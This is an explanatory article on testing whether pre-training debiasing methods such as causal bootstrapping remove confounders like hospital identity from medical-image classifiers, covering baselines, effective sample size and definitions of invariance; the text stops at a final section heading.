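# How to judge whether a debiasing method applied before training yields an unbiased model

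## Confounding in training data, and the question of whether it has been removed

A machine-learning classifier learns from examples to predict a label from an input. Some of the patterns it finds hold only because of how people collected the examples. If most pictures of sick patients came from one hospital, a classifier can do well by recognising the hospital, and it may then fail on pictures from a new hospital. Researchers call such a pattern a spurious correlation, and the variable behind it, here the hospital, a confounder. Some remedies change the data before training, by resampling, reweighting or adding examples, so that the confounder no longer predicts the label. Checking whether such a remedy has worked is hard, because the score engineers normally report can go up when the classifier relies on the confounder.

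In a much-cited example, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and the Indiana University network. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2 percent of the Mount Sinai images but in only 1.2 percent of those from NIH and 1.0 percent of those from Indiana. A neural network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images together reached an AUC of 0.931 on other patients from the same two places.

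AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a model ranks cases. It equals the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, as *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) proves. A perfect ranking gives 1 and a random ranking gives 0.5, however rare the positive cases are, as the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains.

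The 0.931 overstated how well the network read lungs. It scored only 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone. Knowing which hospital an image came from helps only in the pooled set, and there it helps a great deal. Zech and colleagues scored every image by its hospital's average pneumonia rate, ignoring the image itself, and reached 0.861. About 91 percent of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai, compared with about 20 percent of the images without pneumonia. In a random pair with one image from each class, the pneumonia image therefore comes from Mount Sinai and the other from NIH about 73 percent of the time, and the rule ranks the pair correctly. In about another 25 percent of pairs, both images come from the same hospital and tie. Ties count half, which brings the total to about 0.86.

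The network could certainly detect which hospital an image came from. A second network, trained to name the hospital, correctly identified 99.95 percent of NIH images and 99.98 percent of Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the field of view. Cropping out the token would not have helped much, because when the team divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95 percent certainty.

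To test whether the network actually used the hospital to predict pneumonia, the team drew cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Every cohort had pneumonia in 5 percent of patients overall, and only the split of cases between the hospitals varied. When both hospitals had a rate of 5 percent, the network scored 0.739 on internal test data and 0.732 at Indiana. When the rate was 9.9 percent at Mount Sinai and 0.1 percent at NIH, it scored 0.899 internally and 0.641 at Indiana. The drop from 0.732 to 0.641 is only suggestive, because Indiana had just 39 pneumonia images and the confidence intervals overlap. The gap between 0.899 and 0.641 is far too large to be due to chance.

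### Label, input, confounder, mediator

The label, Y, is what the classifier must predict, here whether the X-ray shows pneumonia. The input, X, is the data it predicts from, here the pixels of the X-ray. The confounder, U, is a variable related to both X and Y, here the hospital. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) lists "shortcuts", "spurious correlations", "Clever Hans behavior" and "confounders" as names for the same phenomenon.

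In a causal graph, each variable is a point, and an arrow runs from each cause to its effect. The simplest graph in *Pulling Up by the Causal Bootstraps* (Gowda, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) has three arrows. One runs from the label Y to the pixels X, because pneumonia changes how lungs look. Another runs from the hospital U to X, because hospitals use different machines and image processing. The third runs from U to Y, because hospitals see different patients. Most of the Mount Sinai images, for example, were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. The label and pixels are therefore connected both directly and through the hospital, and the connection through the hospital is spurious.

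A mediator, Z, is a variable through which the label, Y, affects the input, X, with arrows running from Y to Z and from Z to X. Gowda and colleagues give a disease biomarker as an example. Under certain conditions, data on the mediator can be used to correct for the confounding even when nobody recorded the confounder.

The arrow from disease to image is an assumption that needs checking. In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) suggest asking whether the label would have been different if someone had digitally edited the image beforehand. A laboratory result would not change, so in that case the disease causes the image. A radiologist's report might well change, though it may also draw on blood tests and other information outside the image. The pneumonia labels in the X-ray study came from such reports. At Mount Sinai, a case was labelled positive whenever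 the radiologist explicitly mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, which was a looser standard than at the other two sites. Some of the 34.2 percent may therefore reflect labelling practice rather than illness.

Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023), in *No Fair Lunch*, sort such differences into prevalence (how common the disease is in each group), presentation (how it shows in the image) and annotation (how people label it). They show that a harmful difference and a legitimate one can look identical in the data, so a correction always depends on knowledge from outside the data. They think resampling may be sound for unfair differences in prevalence, but they doubt that any general remedy exists for unfair differences in presentation short of collecting better data.

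### Observing a label and setting it

There are two ways to find out what X-rays of pneumonia look like. One is to collect X-rays from people who have it. The other is to imagine giving people pneumonia at random, whichever hospital they attend, and X-raying them afterwards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* explains the difference in general terms. Observing a variable's value also tells us about the causes of that value. Intervening to set the value overrides those causes, and in the graph this deletes every arrow that points into the variable. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes do(y) for setting Y to y. For the three-arrow graph the two distributions are:

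P(x | y) = Σᵤ P(x | y, u) · P(u | y)

P(x | do(y)) = Σᵤ P(x | y, u) · P(u)

Only the last factor differs. In the pooled NIH and Mount Sinai data, P(u | y) for Mount Sinai is about 91 percent among pneumonia images and 20 percent among the others. P(u) is 27 percent, Mount Sinai's share of all the images. Under observation, an image with the Mount Sinai look probably came from Mount Sinai, and is therefore much more likely to show pneumonia. Under intervention, both classes contain the same 27 percent, so the hospital's look carries no information about the label. Nobody can perform this intervention on patients, but anyone who knows which hospital each image came from can imitate it by sampling the images with suitable weights. The resampling method in *Causal bootstrapping* (Little and Badawy, 2020) is based on this idea.

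Gowda and colleagues name three kinds of data accordingly:

- Confounded data come from a process with confounding, such as the pooled X-rays.
- Unconfounded data come from a process that never had it, such as a collection in which every hospital has the same share of pneumonia for every kind of patient and scanner.
- Deconfounded data come from a confounded process, and someone has corrected them before training.

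Calling a dataset "deconfounded" means that someone tried to remove the confounding, but the attempt may have failed. Suppose an engineer equalises the pneumonia rate between Mount Sinai and NIH. This would leave in place a correlation between department and pneumonia inside Mount Sinai, where 41.1 percent of portable X-rays from inpatient wards showed pneumonia, against 32.8 percent of those from the emergency department. Zech and colleagues found that a network could tell the two departments apart with no errors on 6,254 test images. The departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with inverted colours. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

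### Ordinary training and the worst group

Empirical risk minimization (ERM), the standard way to train a model, chooses the parameters that give the lowest average error over the training examples. A pattern that is right for most examples lowers that average even if it is wrong for a small minority. ERM has no step to counter confounding, so it is the natural baseline for any debiasing method.

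Worst-group accuracy makes that minority visible. An evaluator divides the test data into groups, computes the accuracy in each and reports the lowest. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) defines groups by the combination of label and confounder, and *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) keeps that definition. Two hospitals and two diagnoses would give four groups, and a classifier that relied on the hospital would do badly on NIH patients with pneumonia and on Mount Sinai patients without it. Grouping by hospital alone would mix each of these groups with easier cases and could hide the failure.

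The effect is large in Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa and colleagues made by pasting photographs of birds onto backgrounds so that waterbirds mostly appear over water and landbirds over land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land. A network trained by ERM classified 97.3 percent of test pictures correctly on average, but only 60.0 percent in its worst group.

### Two meanings of "pre-training"

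Gowda and colleagues use "pre-training debiasing" to mean correcting the data before any training, so that an ordinary learner can then be trained on it. "Debiasing before training" is less ambiguous, because most of the field now uses "pre-training" for the first, large-scale stage of training. In that stage a language model learns from a huge body of text, and a shorter stage, fine-tuning, then adapts it to particular tasks. Image models go through the same two stages. The pneumonia network, for example, started from weights already trained to classify everyday photographs.

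Both meanings can apply to one project. A team might carefully deconfound its X-rays and then use them to fine-tune a foundation model, a large model that others have already trained on broad data. That model may already encode what the team tried to remove. In *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026), a linear classifier using such models' internal representations of chest X-rays identified the correct institution out of 37 with an accuracy of 0.466, and the correct scanner manufacturer out of 15 with an accuracy of 0.857. In pathology, all ten foundation models in one comparison also strongly represented the medical centre that a tissue image came from, and their errors followed confounders from the same centre, according to *Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure* (2026).

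The linear classifier's success is weaker evidence than the errors. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), a review, cautions that even if the hospital can be identified from a model's representation, the model may not rely on that information for the diagnosis. The information can also remain after a successful correction, so finding it does not show that the correction failed.

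### Why the usual score cannot settle the matter

Engineers usually judge a classifier on held-out data, which come from the same source as the training data but are not used in training. If the training data are confounded, so are the held-out data, and a model that uses the hospital to make predictions scores higher than one that ignores it.

The cohorts in the X-ray experiment show the credit, but each cohort had its own internal test images, so the 0.739 and the 0.899 do not compare two models on the same data. Little and Badawy did compare two models on the same data, using voice recordings from people with and without Parkinson's disease. The recordings came from three experiments in different laboratories and languages, with different numbers of recordings from each, so a classifier could score higher by detecting the experiment instead of the disease. Little and Badawy trained one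 classifier on the original data and another on data deconfounded by resampling, then tested both on the same two sets. Guessing would have scored 50 percent.

| Training data | Accuracy on confounded test data | Accuracy on unconfounded test data |
|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 90% | 57% |
| Deconfounded | 73% | 69% |

Anyone who looked only at the confounded test would have kept the model that performs barely better than chance once the confounding is removed.

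Debiasing does not always lower a model's score on the ordinary test. In another of Little and Badawy's experiments, models identified handwritten digits in images whose brightness depended on the digit. On confounded test data, the confounded model scored 96 percent and the deconfounded model 97 percent, presumably because a digit can be identified by its shape alone. On unconfounded data they scored 58 and 93 percent, a large difference that the ordinary test did not detect.

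Gowda and colleagues say that testing only on confounded data is standard practice and potentially misleading. Clinical use may not expose a misleading result either because, as Castro and colleagues point out, the images a deployed system receives have no confirmed labels.

A lower score on the ordinary test does not prove success either. The Parkinson's classifier's score could have fallen from 90 to 73 percent because the classifier stopped using the recording conditions, or because the resampling discarded useful recordings and made it worse at everything. Its score rose from 57 to 69 percent on a test set without the confounding, which is evidence against the second explanation.

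## Debiasing methods and the baselines they are compared with

Little and Badawy call the resampling they applied to the Parkinson's recordings causal bootstrapping. An ordinary bootstrap makes a new dataset by drawing examples at random from an old one with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all. Each example has the same chance of being drawn. Causal bootstrapping gives examples unequal chances, so that the new dataset resembles one in which somebody had set the labels by intervention. Gowda and colleagues extended the method to more kinds of data and tried it on deep neural networks, whereas Little and Badawy had used simpler classifiers.

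Judging a debiasing method requires training other models for comparison, because the debiased model's score alone is weak evidence that the method helped. The model may be robust because the method worked, but it's also possible that the data had no bias that mattered, or that a much simpler correction would have worked as well.

### From a causal graph to a new training set

The procedure has four steps: check that the data can answer the causal question, compute a weight for every example, draw a new dataset with those weights, and train any ordinary learner on it.

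The check concerns P(x | do(y)), which is identifiable if the causal graph and the distribution of the recorded variables determine it uniquely. Suppose nobody recorded the hospital, and sick patients' images tend to have a dark border. The disease might darken the border, or the hospital with most of the sick patients might have a scanner that does. Both explanations predict the same images with the same labels, so collecting more of them would not show which is right. *A Causal Bootstrap for Diverse Image Generation under Unobserved Confounding* (2026), which presents a different method despite its name, makes this point about image generators. It uses a set of digits in which a hidden variable influences both digit and colour, and fitting those images well does not determine which causal prediction is correct.

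Pearl's do-calculus determines whether the distribution P(x | do(y)) is identifiable for a given graph. It consists of three rules for turning expressions that contain do() into ordinary probabilities, and the distribution is identifiable if and only if these rules can remove do() from it. If they cannot, Gowda and colleagues' algorithm stops and reports failure. The check assumes the graph is correct, so a wrong graph can pass it as easily as a right one.

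When the hospital is on record, the formula from the previous section applies. Replacing P(x | y, u) with P(x, y, u) / P(y, u) turns it, for a class c, into

P(x | do(c)) = Σᵤ P(x, c, u) / P(c | u)

The data themselves provide an estimate of P(x, c, u), in which each of the N scans counts for 1/N. Scan n therefore gets the weight

wₙ(c) = 1[yₙ = c] / (N · P(c | uₙ))

The term 1[yₙ = c] is 1 if the scan has label c and 0 otherwise, so only scans of sick patients can enter the sick class. P(c | uₙ) is the share of patients with label c at the scan's hospital. The weight is larger when the label is rarer at that hospital. Little and Badawy show that averages computed with these weights equal those from inverse probability weighting, a classical way to estimate a treatment's effect without a randomised trial.

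For each class, the algorithm then draws as many scans as the class originally had, with probabilities proportional to the weights. This preserves the balance between the classes, although Little and Badawy note that the user may choose any other balance. The model is trained only on the pixels and labels of the new dataset. The hospital is needed to compute the weights but not to use the finished model.

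### A thousand scans from two hospitals

Take 1,000 scans, half of them from sick patients:

| | Hospital 1 | Hospital 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Sick | 475 | 25 |
| Healthy | 25 | 475 |

A classifier that recognised only the hospital would be right 95 percent of the time, because 95 percent of patients at hospital 1 are sick, compared with 5 percent at hospital 0. Of the sick patients' scans, 475 come from hospital 1 and 25 from hospital 0. Each scan from hospital 1 has a weight of 1/950 and each scan from hospital 0 has a weight of 1/50, so the total weight for each hospital is 0.5. About 250 of the 500 draws for the sick class therefore come from each hospital. The healthy class works the same way with the hospitals swapped, so in the new dataset the hospital carries no information about the diagnosis.

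In this balanced set, the 250 draws from hospital 0 come from only 25 scans, so each scan appears about ten times. The other 250 draws come from hospital 1's 475 scans, about 280 of which never appear. The new sick class therefore has 500 entries but only about 220 different scans, and half of those entries come from 25 patients. If three of those patients happen to have a pacemaker, about 30 entries will show one, and resampling will have strengthened a chance correlation between pacemakers and sickness while removing the one between hospital and sickness.

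Statisticians measure such a loss by the effective sample size, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. The weights here sum to 1, so for the sick class it is

1 / (475 × (1/950)² + 25 × (1/50)²) = 95

An average computed with these weights is about as uncertain as a plain average over 95 scans, compared with 500 before the correction. This figure is only a rough guide for training, because a neural network does more than compute averages. In a balanced design like this one, the effective sample is a fraction 4q(1 − q) of the original, where the agreement rate q is the share of cases in which the confounder points to the true label. The fraction is 75 percent at q = 0.75 and 19 percent at q = 0.95. At q = 1 the correction is impossible, because hospital 0 has no sick patients to copy. Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *DeconDTN-Toolkit* that confounders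 with many values make the problem worse, since the rarest category limits the effective sample.

The copies can also make the test results too optimistic. If an engineer resamples first and then sets aside a random fifth of the data for testing, a scan with ten copies has about a 90 percent chance of appearing in both the training and test data. A network that has memorised the scan in training can then classify it correctly in the test. Little and Badawy warn of this problem and recommend that the training and test data share no original observation. The simplest way to ensure this is to divide the patients before resampling.

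### When nobody recorded the confounder

Without a record of the hospital, nobody can compute P(c | uₙ). A mediator can then take its place if it meets the front-door criterion. Suppose the mediator is a marker in the blood. The disease must affect the image only through the marker. Nothing may confound the disease and the marker, and any confounding between the marker and the image must pass through the disease. In particular, the hospital may not influence the marker except by way of the disease. If all this holds, the weight is

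wₙ(c) = P(zₙ | c) / (N · P(zₙ | yₙ))

The term 1[yₙ = c] has disappeared. Scans of healthy patients can now enter the sick class, and the algorithm relabels them as sick. This looks like a mistake, but the numbers show why it works. Assume that the marker is present in 95 percent of sick patients and 5 percent of healthy ones, the rates in Gowda and colleagues' simulations. With 500 patients of each kind, the draws for the sick class come out as follows:

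| Original patient | Scans | Weight times N | Share of the draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sick, marker present | 475 | 1 | 47.5% |
| Sick, marker absent | 25 | 1 | 2.5% |
| Healthy, marker present | 25 | 19 | 47.5% |
| Healthy, marker absent | 475 | 1/19 | 2.5% |

The marker is present in 95 percent of the draws for the new sick class, as it should be for sick patients. Half of these draws come from patients who really were sick and half from patients who were healthy, and the new healthy class is the same even mixture. Because 95 percent of the sick patients and 5 percent of the healthy ones attended hospital 1, each new class has 50 percent of its patients from each hospital. The weights have balanced the hospitals even though nobody knew which hospital each scan came from.

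The relabelling is harmless only if the disease affects the image only through the marker. In that case, healthy and sick patients with the marker have the same kind of image. If the disease also changes the image in other ways, many of the new labels are wrong. The loss of information is about as severe as before. The 25 healthy patients with the marker each appear 9.5 times on average, and the effective sample size for the sick class is about 105, from a pool of 1,000 scans.

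Convincing mediators of this kind are rare. The usual textbook example is tar in the lungs, which links smoking to cancer. Gowda and colleagues generated the mediator artificially in their experiments, and Little and Badawy tested this version only on simulated data and on digits with an artificial mediator. The criterion therefore held by construction, so the results don't show whether a hospital's own biomarker would satisfy it. *Front Door Reducibility* (2025) widens the range of usable graphs by grouping variables until a complicated graph takes the front-door form, but a suitable mediator must still exist and have been measured.

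### Five scenarios and four kinds of model

Gowda and colleagues distinguish five scenarios by how the confounding arises and what the data collectors recorded. In the first, the confounder, such as the hospital, is recorded. In the second, a mediator is recorded as well. In the partly observed scenario, one confounder is recorded and another is hidden. For example, the US Affordable Care Act requires the collection of data on patients' race but not on their socioeconomic position. In the hidden scenario, only the mediator is recorded, perhaps because nobody thought of the confounder or because privacy rules forbid recording it. In the last scenario, biased care, the confounder also influences how much care a patient receives, as when race affects who gets priority.

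The comparison covers four kinds of model across these scenarios. "Simple" is ordinary training on the original images and labels. "Informative features" also uses the original data but gives the network the confounder or the mediator as additional inputs. "Data augmentation" here means upsampling, which repeats examples within each label until every value of the confounder is equally common. The fourth is causal bootstrapping. Simple and Informative features can run in every scenario, but neither corrects the data. The table shows what the two correcting methods can do.

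| Scenario | Recorded besides image and label | Can upsampling correct it? | Causal bootstrapping weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed confounder | U | Yes | 1[yₙ = c] / (N · P(c given uₙ)) |
| Observed confounder with mediator | U and Z | Yes | P(zₙ given c) / (N · P(zₙ given uₙ)) |
| Partly observed confounders with mediator | Z and some of the confounders | Only in part | P(zₙ given c) / (N · P(zₙ given uₙ, yₙ)) |
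| Hidden confounder with mediator | Z | No | P(zₙ given c) / (N · P(zₙ given yₙ)) |
| Observed confounder with biased care | U and the level of care | Yes | As for an observed confounder |

In the biased-care case, summing over the level of care in Gowda and colleagues' formula removes it and leaves the weight for an observed confounder. Recording only some of the confounders also changes little. The mediator depends only on the label, so P(z given u, y) and P(z given y) agree in a large sample.

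Having both the confounder and the mediator helps. In the example with 1,000 scans, the weight that uses both gives an effective sample of 190 for the sick class, twice the 95 from using the hospital alone. The sample is larger because using both lets the algorithm include suitable scans of healthy patients.

### Generating new examples in place of copies

Mao and Little (2025; first version 2024) try to avoid the repeated scans in a follow-up, *Mechanism Learning*. They keep the weights for a hidden confounder with a mediator. For each class, they fit a Gaussian mixture (a sum of bell-shaped clouds) to the weighted data and draw new examples from it, no two of which are identical. Little and Badawy had already considered similar smoothing, and had warned that with high-dimensional inputs such as images, the smoothed examples may be far from the true distribution unless the sample is large.

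Mao and Little compared three models that sorted head scans from 82 patients into five kinds of bleeding or none. They had no unconfounded scans for testing, so they drew a "non-confounded" test set from their own fitted mixtures. On this set, the new method reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.976, compared with 0.900 for causal bootstrapping and 0.840 for ordinary training. This test favours the new method, because its training examples came from the same mixtures. On held-out original scans, the new method scored 0.918 and ordinary training 0.935, but those scans carry the original confounding and so favour the ordinary model.

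The mediator may also be invalid. It was the outline of the bleeding, which radiologists had drawn on the scans. If a scanner's image quality affects where they draw the outline, the scanner influences the mediator directly, and the front-door criterion fails.

### Was there any bias to remove?

The confounded baseline, which Gowda and colleagues call Simple, has the same architecture as the debiased model and takes the same images as input, but it learns from the original data. If it does as well on test data without the confounding as on test data with it, the network relied little on the confounder, and good performance by the debiased model is not evidence that the correction worked. This can happen when the label is easy to see in the image.

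The training sets for the debiased model and the baseline should differ only in the correction. In Mao and Little's head scans, more than 80 percent of the slices showed no bleeding, and some kinds of bleeding made up less than 2 percent. They generated 5,000 examples per class for the debiased models, so they oversampled the original data to 5,000 per class for the baseline. Otherwise the debiased models would also have had the advantage of balanced classes.

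Balancing the classes alone can raise worst-group accuracy. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) compared simple ways of balancing data on four benchmarks: Waterbirds, celebrity photographs, sentence pairs and online comments. They defined groups by label and confounder together. Ordinary training reached an average worst-group accuracy of 73.5 percent, and drawing the classes equally often, without using the confounder, raised this to 76.2 percent. If a debiasing method also balances the classes but its baseline does not, such a gain could be mistaken for an effect of deconfounding.

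### Would simple rebalancing have done as well?

A new method should also outperform upsampling, the obvious remedy. When the confounder is recorded, upsampling is very close to causal bootstrapping. In the example, it would include each of the 25 rare scans 19 times to match the 475 common ones, so that half the sick class would again come from each hospital. The methods differ when the hospitals contribute unequal numbers of scans. With the pooled NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays, causal bootstrapping would keep Mount Sinai's share at 27 percent in both classes, while upsampling would raise it to 50 percent. Either way, the hospital would no longer predict the diagnosis, which fits Gowda and colleagues' finding that the two methods differed little wherever upsampling could fully correct the data. The case for causal bootstrapping depends on hidden confounders, where upsampling is impossible and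 causal bootstrapping needs a mediator.

Youbi Idrissi and colleagues recommend trying subsampling first, which cuts every group to the size of the smallest. In the example, it would keep 25 scans in each of the four groups and discard the other 900. On their benchmarks, subsampling reached an average worst-group accuracy of 78.8 percent, and sampling all groups equally often without discarding any data reached 78.4 percent.

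The best of the more elaborate methods was group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which gives groups with high error more weight during training. It reached 80.5 percent, but its lead over subsampling came entirely from the sentence-pair benchmark. On the other three benchmarks, subsampling averaged 82.2 percent and group DRO 81.3 percent. Subsampling also took about 5 minutes for each pass through the data, while group DRO took 39. In their 2026 benchmark, Tan and colleagues found that simple up- and downsampling beat most of the complex methods they tried.

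Subsampling and upsampling both belong in the comparison because large networks respond to them differently. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) studied networks with far more parameters than they need to fit the training data. Making a network larger increased its worst-group error when it was trained with reweighted groups, but reduced it when the groups were subsampled. On the celebrity photographs, a large network trained on subsampled data had a worst-group error of 15.1 percent, compared with 25.6 percent for a small network trained with reweighting, although their average errors were almost the same.

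Youbi Idrissi and colleagues illustrate a likely reason with a linear classifier whose inputs include one reliable feature, one spurious feature that is easier to learn, and 1,200 features of pure noise. Under ordinary training, the classifier uses the spurious feature for the majority and memorises the minority examples by their noise. Subsampling removes the majority's advantage, so the classifier learns the reliable feature. Reweighting has the same effect, but only if training stops at the right moment. Causal bootstrapping repeats rare scans many times, which resembles reweighting, so a large network can memorise them too. If causal bootstrapping beats upsampling but loses to subsampling, the resampling has a drawback that a comparison with upsampling alone would not reveal.

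### How good could the model have been?

A third kind of baseline is a model trained on unconfounded data. It shows how well the same network can do the task without confounding, and so how much of the possible improvement the debiasing has achieved. Gowda and colleagues trained and tested such models to measure how hard each task was. Mao and Little used a similar baseline in a simulation with two input features, where they could plot its decision boundary next to those of the debiased models.

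A fair comparison also depends on sample size. In the example, the natural reference is a model trained on 1,000 scans, with 250 in each combination of hospital and diagnosis. If this model reaches an AUC of 0.80 on unconfounded test data and the debiased model reaches 0.74, the gap might come from bias that the correction left behind or from the information lost when 25 patients represent half a class. A second reference model, trained on about 190 unconfounded scans, 95 per class, helps distinguish between these explanations. If it also scores about 0.74, the loss of information is enough to explain the gap. If it scores 0.80, the small sample is probably not the cause, and leftover bias is more likely.

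Such a reference is seldom available for data that were confounded to begin with. Researchers can easily build one when they create the confounding themselves by selecting from a larger collection in which every combination is well represented.

### Models that receive different inputs

Informative features poses a separate problem, because the network receives the confounder or the mediator when it makes a prediction as well as during training. Adding a confounder to the inputs may look like the statistician's habit of "controlling for" it. For a classifier the effect can be the opposite. By Bayes' rule,

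P(y | x, u) ∝ P(x | y, u) · P(y | u)

The last factor is the share of each diagnosis at each hospital in the training data. A network that learns this formula accurately also learns the spurious correlation, and will apply it wherever the network is used.

A mediator raises a different difficulty because it contains real information about the label. In Gowda and colleagues' simulations, the mediator is a marker that agrees with the diagnosis 95 percent of the time. When the confounder agreed with the label equally often, Informative features had an AUC of 0.893 on unconfounded chest X-rays, compared with 0.745 for causal bootstrapping. This gap does not show that Informative features was less biased, because it used the marker and the debiased model did not. The marker alone would have had an AUC of 0.95, so adding the image and the hospital made the prediction worse. A baseline that used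 only the mediator would have shown this.

Gowda and colleagues also say that Informative features receives both the mediator and the confounder in the hidden-confounder scenario. A real user would have only the mediator there, so nobody could build this model in practice. Even when the inputs are available, a clinic would have to pay for the blood test for every new patient, while causal bootstrapping needs it only for the patients in the training data. A fair test of the correction itself would give both models the image alone, or both the image and the marker.

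## What "unbiased" can mean, and how to test each meaning directly

Engineers who call a classifier unbiased with respect to the hospital may mean one of four things. The first is that a patient's prediction would have been the same if that patient had gone to another hospital. The second is that, among sick patients and separately among healthy ones, predictions have the same distribution at every hospital. The third is that the error rate stays the same when the share of sick patients at each hospital changes. The fourth is that the network's internal values contain no information about the hospital. A model can have some of these properties without the others, so each needs its own test.

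### Four definitions

Let f(X) be the model's prediction. Let X(u) be the input the model would have received if someone had set the confounder to u and left everything else alone, for example the X-ray the same patient would have had at hospital u. The symbol ⊥ means "is statistically independent of", and a vertical bar means "given".

- Counterfactual invariance: f(X(u)) = f(X(u′)) for all values u and u′, except with probability zero. Each patient would get the same prediction at either hospital.
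- Conditional independence: f(X) ⊥ U | Y. Among sick patients, the predictions have the same distribution at both hospitals, and the same is true among healthy patients.
- Constant error, also called risk invariance: the average loss stays the same when P(Y | U) changes, as long as P(Y) and P(X | Y, U) do not. The hospitals may swap their disease rates, but the overall share of sick patients stays fixed, and each kind of patient at each hospital still produces the same kind of image.
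- Absence from the representation: φ(X) ⊥ U, where φ(X) is the list of internal values from which the network computes its prediction. Seeing φ(X) does not help anyone guess the hospital.

*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) introduced the first definition, counterfactual invariance, to make sense of stress tests, which engineers already used. In a stress test, the engineer changes a detail that should not matter, such as turning "tasty Mexican food" into "tasty Indian food" in a review, and checks whether the predicted sentiment changes. Fairness researchers, who usually take U to be sex or race, call conditional independence "separation" or "equalized odds" and the unconditional version, f(X) ⊥ U, "demographic parity".

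The "everything else" in the definition of X(u) has to include the disease. In the three-arrow graph from the first section, U has an arrow into Y, so changing U could change whether the patient is sick. If it did, even a perfect classifier would change its prediction. When the label causes the input, as a disease does, Veitch and colleagues avoid this problem by giving U no effect on Y. Instead, U and Y are linked by a common cause or by selection, in which both affect which cases enter the dataset.

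### What invariance implies in ordinary data

Ordinary data contain each patient's X-ray from only one hospital, so they cannot show whether a model is counterfactually invariant. Veitch and colleagues therefore derived conditions that an invariant predictor must satisfy in such data. Which condition applies depends on whether the label causes the input or the input causes the label.

An invariant predictor can use only the part of the input that U does not affect. In an X-ray, this might be the shadow of an infected lung, rather than the contrast or the metal token. The disease causes the shadow, so if hospital 1 has more sick patients, its images contain more shadows, and the predictions will rightly differ between the hospitals. Among sick patients alone, the shadow does not depend on the hospital. An invariant predictor must therefore satisfy f(X) ⊥ U | Y, but it need not satisfy f(X)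 ⊥ U.

The opposite holds for some tasks in which the input causes the label. Veitch and colleagues consider predicting from the text of a product review whether readers will vote it helpful, with the review's sentiment as U. In a simplified version, all book reviews are positive, all clothing reviews are negative, and half of each are well written. Readers mark a review as helpful if it is well written or about a book. A predictor that uses only the quality of the writing is invariant to sentiment, and across all reviews its predictions are independent of sentiment. But among the helpful reviews, all of the negative ones are well written and only half of the positive ones are, so a test for f(X) ⊥ U | Y would wrongly reject this predictor.

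| Causal direction | Why U and Y are linked | What an invariant predictor must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Label causes input | Confounding, selection or both | f(X) ⊥ U given Y |
| Input causes label | Confounding only | f(X) ⊥ U |
| Input causes label | Selection only, and the link is purely spurious | f(X) ⊥ U given Y |

A link between U and Y is purely spurious if U and the part of the input that U does not affect together contain all the information the input has about Y. Reviews may not meet this condition. An enthusiastic customer might write a longer and more detailed review, and readers might find the detail helpful. Sentiment would then affect a feature of the text that contributes to its helpfulness.

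The direction of causation is not always obvious. In the X-ray study, for example, the pneumonia labels came from radiologists' reports, so some of the causation runs from input to label, and the choice of test needs justification.

### From independence to constant error

Makar and D'Amour (2022), in *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction*, give a short proof that conditional independence leads to constant error when the label causes the input. Let R(u, y) be the average loss among patients with label y at hospital u. The overall error is

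Error = Σᵧ P(y) · [P(U=0 | y) · R(0, y) + P(U=1 | y) · R(1, y)]

When the link between hospital and diagnosis changes, only the shares P(U | y) change. Conditional independence makes R(0, y) equal to R(1, y), so the model's error does not depend on how the patients with label y are divided between the hospitals. Suppose the model is wrong about 20 percent of sick patients and 10 percent of healthy ones at both hospitals, and half of all patients are sick. Its overall error is 15 percent whether hospital 1 treats 95 percent or 5 percent of the sick patients.

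The proof assumes that P(Y) and P(X | Y, U) are fixed. If only 10 percent of patients were sick, the same model's error would change to 11 percent for reasons unrelated to the hospital. If hospital 1 bought a new scanner, R(1, y) itself could change. The converse of the implication also does not hold, because different distributions of predictions can have the same average loss, and errors in different groups can offset each other.

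Makar and D'Amour then show that the best predictor with constant error also satisfies conditional independence, assuming that the disease affects the image only through features that can be recovered from the image whatever the value of U. They find this assumption plausible for pneumonia and sex, since pneumonia looks much the same in men and women, but not for heart conditions and age, since the same condition produces very different electrocardiograms in a child and an adult.

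A proposition in the 2026 benchmark paper by Tan and colleagues connects counterfactual invariance directly to constant error. It holds without further conditions when the label causes the input. When the input causes the label, it requires that the link between U and the label be purely spurious and that changing U not change anyone's label. The second condition is hard to reconcile with the paper's own causal graph, in which U is a cause of Y. Tan and colleagues also aim for f(X) ⊥ U | Y in both cases, whereas the theorem of Veitch and colleagues requires f(X) ⊥ U when the input causes the label and the link comes from confounding alone.

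A predictor with constant error may not have the lowest possible error. For example, an invariant predictor of helpfulness would have to ignore the extra detail in enthusiastic reviews, even if readers everywhere valued that detail. Veitch and colleagues show that the best invariant predictor also performs best in the worst case only under added conditions, chiefly that the link is purely spurious.

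### Why independence does not guarantee invariance

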